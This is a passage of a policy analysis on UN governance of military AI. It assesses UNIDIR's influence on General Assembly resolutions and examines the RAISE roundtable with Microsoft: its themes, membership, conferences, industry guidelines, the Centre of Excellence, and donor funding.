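UNIDIR submitted its road map in the first half of 2025. That autumn the Netherlands proposed a meeting, which the Assembly ordered in December. This timing is consistent with states having followed UNIDIR's advice, but the Assembly had just moved from a report to consultations on autonomous weapons, and the sponsors could have repeated that sequence for military AI without advice from UNIDIR.

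Shared wording is also weak evidence. The road map and the later resolutions both use the terms "responsible" AI and "life cycle", but both were already in resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024). That resolution affirms that international law applies throughout a system's life cycle, which is also an obvious starting point for the principles in part (a). Another phrase, "shared baseline", may have come from a sponsor. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*, its 2025 statement to the First Committee, used it to describe the proposed exchange, and UNODA's programme used the same words for the opening session. The phrase is common enough that this may be a coincidence.

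The evidence that states followed UNIDIR's advice would be stronger if a sponsor had credited the institute. In its 2025 statement, the Netherlands named the Secretary-General's report as the basis for new discussions. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegation said it consulted on the draft bilaterally, in smaller groups, in a cross-regional core group and in open meetings. UNIDIR's ideas could have reached the sponsors through the Secretary-General's report, but UNIDIR's contribution was one of 36 in that report.

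The sponsors' own wishes explain more. The Netherlands and South Korea had brought military AI to the Assembly before UNIDIR wrote its road map, and they also help fund the programme that produced it. Most likely, they wanted UN talks and also supported research on the subject, and UNIDIR's researchers reached a similar view of what should happen next. The sponsors need not have bought the recommendation. ABC News reports that the United States and Russia have also funded UNIDIR's new centre on AI, but both governments voted against the 2025 resolution.

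UNIDIR may also have influenced the sponsors earlier, in ways that a comparison of texts can't show. It reports that it began advising the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, the three REAIM hosts, well before 2023. If so, some of its ideas could have been in the sponsors' drafts before they appeared in the road map. UNIDIR's account doesn't identify which ideas the hosts took up. Governments may equally have influenced UNIDIR, since after years of consultations it knew what most of them would accept and could write its advice to suit.

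UNIDIR's advice has not persuaded the main opponents. The United States withdrew its support for the resolutions in 2025 and then stayed away from the exchanges. Russia attended in Geneva but continued to reject binding rules, although the road map proposes only voluntary ones.

The structured dialogue could provide a better test of UNIDIR's influence. UNIDIR has made some specific proposals that were not in the Assembly's instructions for the 2026 exchanges, such as advance notice of certain military exercises involving AI and reports of accidents and near misses. If states adopted one of these in similar terms, and the sponsors had not already been asking for it, the case that UNIDIR influenced them would be much stronger than it is now.

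## What is the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, and who shapes it?

The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) brings officials, company staff and researchers together to discuss AI in security and defence. UNIDIR launched it with Microsoft in March 2024, a year before UNIDIR's road map recommended that states give such participants a formal role in UN talks. RAISE can't make decisions for governments. Its discussions have mattered mainly inside UNIDIR, which has drawn on them for its conferences and for voluntary guidelines it is writing for companies.

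### The Bellagio meeting

RAISE first met at the Bellagio Center in Italy. According to *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a policy brief by Afina and Persi Paoli from later in 2024, participants were meant to review how security and defence organisations already used AI, and then choose priority areas for guidance and policy recommendations. They concentrated on the military because governments were already active in that area. South Korea was preparing the second REAIM summit, and the United States had issued a political declaration on responsible military AI in November 2023.

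The participants chose six themes: building a knowledge base, building trust, the human element, data practices, life-cycle management and destabilisation. UNIDIR researchers Afina and Persi Paoli don't name the participants or explain how the group chose these themes. They also drafted the recommendations under each theme, so the brief is their account of a discussion, not a text that the participants signed.

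### What the policy brief recommends

The knowledge base starts with definitions. Afina and Persi Paoli think universal agreement on these is unattainable, and that arguing about them can delay everything else. They instead propose a "living" lexicon, in which UNIDIR would record how different states and agencies use words such as "autonomy" and "control", and a similar list of risks and harms. They now seem slightly too pessimistic, since the CCW expert group agreed on a text defining LAWS in September 2026, although that took the CCW more than a decade and covers only one kind of weapon.

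The brief divides trust into three parts: trust between states, in the technology, and in the people who build and use it. States should clarify how they interpret the law, and someone then has to translate the legal requirements into technical ones that engineers can follow. Afina and Persi Paoli also want ways to monitor, verify and enforce compliance. They suggest joint exercises for soldiers, officials, companies and campaigners. They think any "red lines" should rest on evidence, not on exaggerated fears.

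The human element includes the old argument over "meaningful human control". Afina and Persi Paoli recommend studying where people improve or worsen a system's performance, and how much human supervision the law requires for particular uses. They say buyers should budget for that supervision from the start, but concede that some states may not be able to afford it. They propose a global network of scientists to develop cheap tools for testing and controlling systems.

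They recommend verifiable standards for how developers collect, store and trade data. They also call for repeated legal reviews and human rights assessments, because a system may change as it learns. One of their examples, that carrying arms means different things in different cultures, reappears in the 2025 road map. This may mean that RAISE influenced UNIDIR's advice to the Secretary-General, but Afina and Persi Paoli worked on both texts and may have brought the example to Bellagio themselves.

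The brief's main proposal for life-cycle management is procurement guidelines that set out what buyers and sellers can expect of each other, including after the sale. The brief also covers retiring systems, which gets little attention elsewhere. An army might pass an outdated system on to someone who doesn't know how it was used before, and the system might then behave unpredictably.

Destabilisation is the most loosely defined theme, covering arms races, hybrid warfare, proliferation and disinformation. Afina and Persi Paoli acknowledge that there is no consensus on what drives it, and first recommend a study. They also want safeguards against the transfer of military AI to malicious actors, and norms for states and companies. The norms could be voluntary or, if states are willing, set out in a treaty.

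Several of the brief's recommendations would create work for UNIDIR or RAISE. UNIDIR would write the lexicon and the list of risks, while RAISE could run exercises and help set up the network of scientists. States, companies and foundations would pay for the research and meetings. The brief is therefore partly an argument for RAISE's own future, though its recommendations may still be good.

### Who belongs to RAISE

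In July 2026, UNIDIR's *RAISE* page listed 26 members. The table groups them by their main employer, although a few have more than one.

| Sector | Members | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | Microsoft (2), Advai, Cassi AI, Fujitsu, Hitachi America |
| Governments | 3 | Defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore, Dutch foreign ministry |
| UN bodies and the Red Cross | 4 | UNIDIR (2), the UN human rights office, the ICRC |
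| Universities, think tanks and other researchers | 13 | Include the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Tsinghua University, the Diplomatic Academy of Russia and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory |

Half the members are researchers, and only three work directly for a government ministry. The two Chinese members and the Russian one, Vadim Kozyulin, come from institutions with ties to their states. They can explain how people in Beijing or Moscow see a problem and bring ideas back, but they can't commit their governments to anything. No member is an American official, although several work for American institutions.

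The regional spread is wide but uneven. Ten members work for institutions based in Europe, counting one in Russia and four at UNIDIR, the UN human rights office and the ICRC, which are all in Geneva. Another six work for institutions in East, South and South-East Asia. One works in Latin America, at a university in Ecuador, and none works at an institution in an Arab country. The Kenyan official and a few researchers work in or on Africa.

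Microsoft is the only one of the largest AI developers with a listed member. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, any Chinese AI company, or Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System. The two small British firms, Advai and Cassi AI, know the defence market, but they can't tell the group much about how the leading laboratories decide which military customers to accept. Stop Killer Robots is also absent, though the ICRC, which wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, is a member.

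These gaps may be smaller than they look. UNIDIR says some members have chosen not to appear on the list, but doesn't give their number or sectors. Anonymity may help an official from a cautious ministry take part, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing how many companies are taking part, or which ones.

### From Seoul to the Global Conferences

UNIDIR and Microsoft hosted a session on the six themes at the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024. They then went to New York for a lunchtime event on 24 October, during the First Committee's session. According to the programme in UNIDIR's *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics* (2024), Afina, Persi Paoli and Michael Karimian of Microsoft were to speak alongside a Kenyan defence official, a UNODA official and a Dutch diplomat. The Netherlands was then sponsoring the draft that became the Assembly's first resolution on military AI. The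 event therefore put Microsoft in front of delegates, alongside one of the draft's sponsors, while the committee was considering the draft, though it doesn't follow that anyone changed the text as a result.

The first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, held in Geneva on 27 and 28 March 2025, was much larger. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* (2025) lists a session on each of the six themes. RAISE members introduced three of these sessions, and Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences introduced the one on destabilisation. Kozyulin joined a panel on the human element with a Nigerian naval officer and a theologian from Rome. China's disarmament ambassador discussed trust with ambassadors from France, Italy, the Netherlands, Pakistan and South Korea. Google, which has no listed member in RAISE, sent a speaker on safety in AI development. The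 programme lists no American government official.

UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) counts more than 500 participants in Geneva and another 6,000 online. UNIDIR's *Call for financial contributions* (2026), which seeks donations for the next conference, says the first "reached over half a million people". That figure probably includes everyone who saw an online post about the conference.

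UNIDIR held the conference shortly before submissions for the Secretary-General's report on military AI were due, and describes it as an ideal place for participants to hone their responses. Microsoft was the only company that contributed to the report, so if the aim was to bring more companies into the UN process, it did not work that year.

The second conference took place on 18 and 19 June 2026, straight after the informal exchanges. UNIDIR (2026) names Microsoft as co-sponsor and lists four tracks instead of the six themes: the technology, its applications, the views of different groups, and future governance. The agenda now included investors as well as governments and industry. The timing made it easy for delegates to hear from companies, but the conference came too late to affect what delegates had said in the exchanges.

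### Guidelines for companies

UNIDIR's most concrete project with industry is a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI, which it is developing with the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR). According to UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, companies' choices about design, data, testing and maintenance affect whether a system is reliable and who is accountable for it. The guidelines are meant to give companies a common baseline and show governments what responsible procurement looks like. They will build on international law, the UN's principles on business and human rights, and the work of RAISE and REAIM.

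This description covers subjects and aims but contains no rules. For instance, it has no rule on whether a company should refuse to sell to an army that skips legal reviews, or cut off a customer that misuses its software. A company's duties and its sales are most likely to conflict on these questions.

UNIDIR names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors. All three have ties to RAISE members, and other contributors have chosen to stay unlisted. Contributing doesn't commit a company to anything or imply that it endorses the result. A company can therefore help write the guidelines, get some credit, and ignore them afterwards. Companies also have some bargaining power over how strict the framework is, because a firm that dislikes the draft can withdraw and UNIDIR regards industry's participation as critical to the framework's usefulness.

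UNIDIR was still consulting in October 2026. Geiss told reporters that defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors would join governments, academics and civil society in consultations that week, ABC News reports. Involving investors makes sense because they can demand that a company follow a voluntary rule that no regulator enforces.

### The Centre of Excellence and its Forum

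RAISE is now part of the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR launched on 17 June 2026, the last day of the informal exchanges. UNIDIR had invited delegates to a breakfast briefing that morning, with Swiss and Pakistani diplomats on the programme. In the invitation, UNIDIR (2026) asked for expressions of interest in supporting the Centre or joining its Forum. The institute's website also places the Global Conference, the industry framework and an online portal of AI policies under the Centre.

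In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Geiss argues that work on AI governance is fragmented because different groups pursue it in parallel without connecting. UNIDIR gives two reasons for adding another platform to this field. The Centre is permanent, so it can keep people talking between summits and UN meetings, and it brings in safety and testing practices from civilian AI. The first reason is stronger, since the Assembly's 2026 exchanges lasted only three days. The Centre's early priorities included AI agents, proliferation, guidance for national strategies and a lexicon. UNIDIR has since published the guidance and a study of agents.

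The Forum followed on 22 October 2026. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026), a UN News report, gives it three tasks:

- develop the framework for responsible industry behaviour;
- write an "AI security lexicon" that clarifies terms such as autonomy, safety and security;
- address the misuse of AI by armed groups that don't belong to a state.

The Forum differs from RAISE mainly in who can join and what they do. RAISE has a list of individual members, who came together around broad themes. The Forum is open to any government, company, university or campaign group "committed to engaging" on the subject, according to UNIDIR, and serves as a consultative body for the Centre. Its participants don't direct the Centre, which UNIDIR manages with expert input from an advisory council.

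Otherwise, RAISE and the Forum overlap a good deal, and only the Forum's work on armed groups looks like a clear addition. The lexicon was the first recommendation in the 2024 policy brief, and the industry framework was under way before the Forum existed. According to Global Issues, Geiss called the Forum the first and only one of its kind in the UN system, though RAISE had already been bringing the same sectors together for more than two years. ABC News found him vague about what the Forum would do.

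### Money and independence

UNIDIR calls RAISE a "neutral, trusted and independent platform" and says that membership doesn't imply any particular position on security or defence. The obvious reason to doubt this description is the role of Microsoft, which sells cloud and AI services to armed forces. Microsoft helped found RAISE, has two of the 26 listed members, co-sponsored the 2026 conference and is helping to write the industry guidelines. It also made its own submission to the Secretary-General. It is the only company listed among the supporters of UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme in the acknowledgements of Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*.

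The sums are small compared with those from governments. The table shows selected contributions in US dollars, taken from the director's reports for the two years (the 2024 figures are from UNIDIR, 2025).

| Donor | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,422,722 | 1,966,585 |
| United States | 1,795,858 | 149,589 |
| United Kingdom | 873,347 | 388,085 |
| France | 311,267 | 201,266 |
| Microsoft | 215,000 | 250,000 |
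| Russia | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| China | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Microsoft gave just over 2 per cent of UNIDIR's voluntary contributions in 2025. The institute could survive without that money, but it was more than any permanent member of the Security Council gave except Britain. Governments can do more damage by withdrawing their funding. An American funding freeze in early 2025 immediately affected six staff positions, and UNIDIR refunded more to the United States that year than it received from the country.

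If Microsoft's money goes to the technology programme, it must cover more than 2 per cent of the funding for work on AI, but the accounts don't divide donations by programme. The programme had about 27 per cent of UNIDIR's staff in 2025. If it also had 27 per cent of the spending, it cost about $3.6 million, and Microsoft's $250,000 would have covered 7 per cent of that. This is a rough guess, and Microsoft's share of the funding for RAISE alone could be far higher, because the 2024 policy brief lists only South Korea and Microsoft as RAISE's supporters.

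Donors also decide how UNIDIR can use most of their money. According to UNIDIR, in 2025 they tied 44 per cent of their funding to specific purposes and 49 per cent to broader programmes, leaving 7 per cent for UNIDIR to spend as it chose.

Geiss told reporters that all five major nuclear powers, rivals in most other respects, had funded the Centre, according to ABC News. The accounts confirm that all five gave money to UNIDIR in 2025, before the Centre opened. For the first quarter of 2026, they list contributions from Britain, Russia and the United States but none from China or France. They don't show what any government gave to the Centre itself.

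The policy brief shows little sign that Microsoft softened it. Afina and Persi Paoli recommend enforcement, human rights assessments and consequences for irresponsible behaviour, which a company seeking light rules would be unlikely to ask for. They also warn against exaggerated fears and want to publicise "success stories" of AI in conflict. Those positions would better suit a company selling AI, but many officials would agree with both. The industry guidelines will be a harder test of independence, because they concern Microsoft's own conduct.

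Published criticism of RAISE is hard to find. This may only mean that few people outside the field have heard of it, since campaigners have mostly criticized governments. UNIDIR has revised its principles for working with private companies, and it discloses how much each donor gives each year. It could also publish what RAISE and the Centre cost and who pays for each, without naming any member who wants to stay anonymous.
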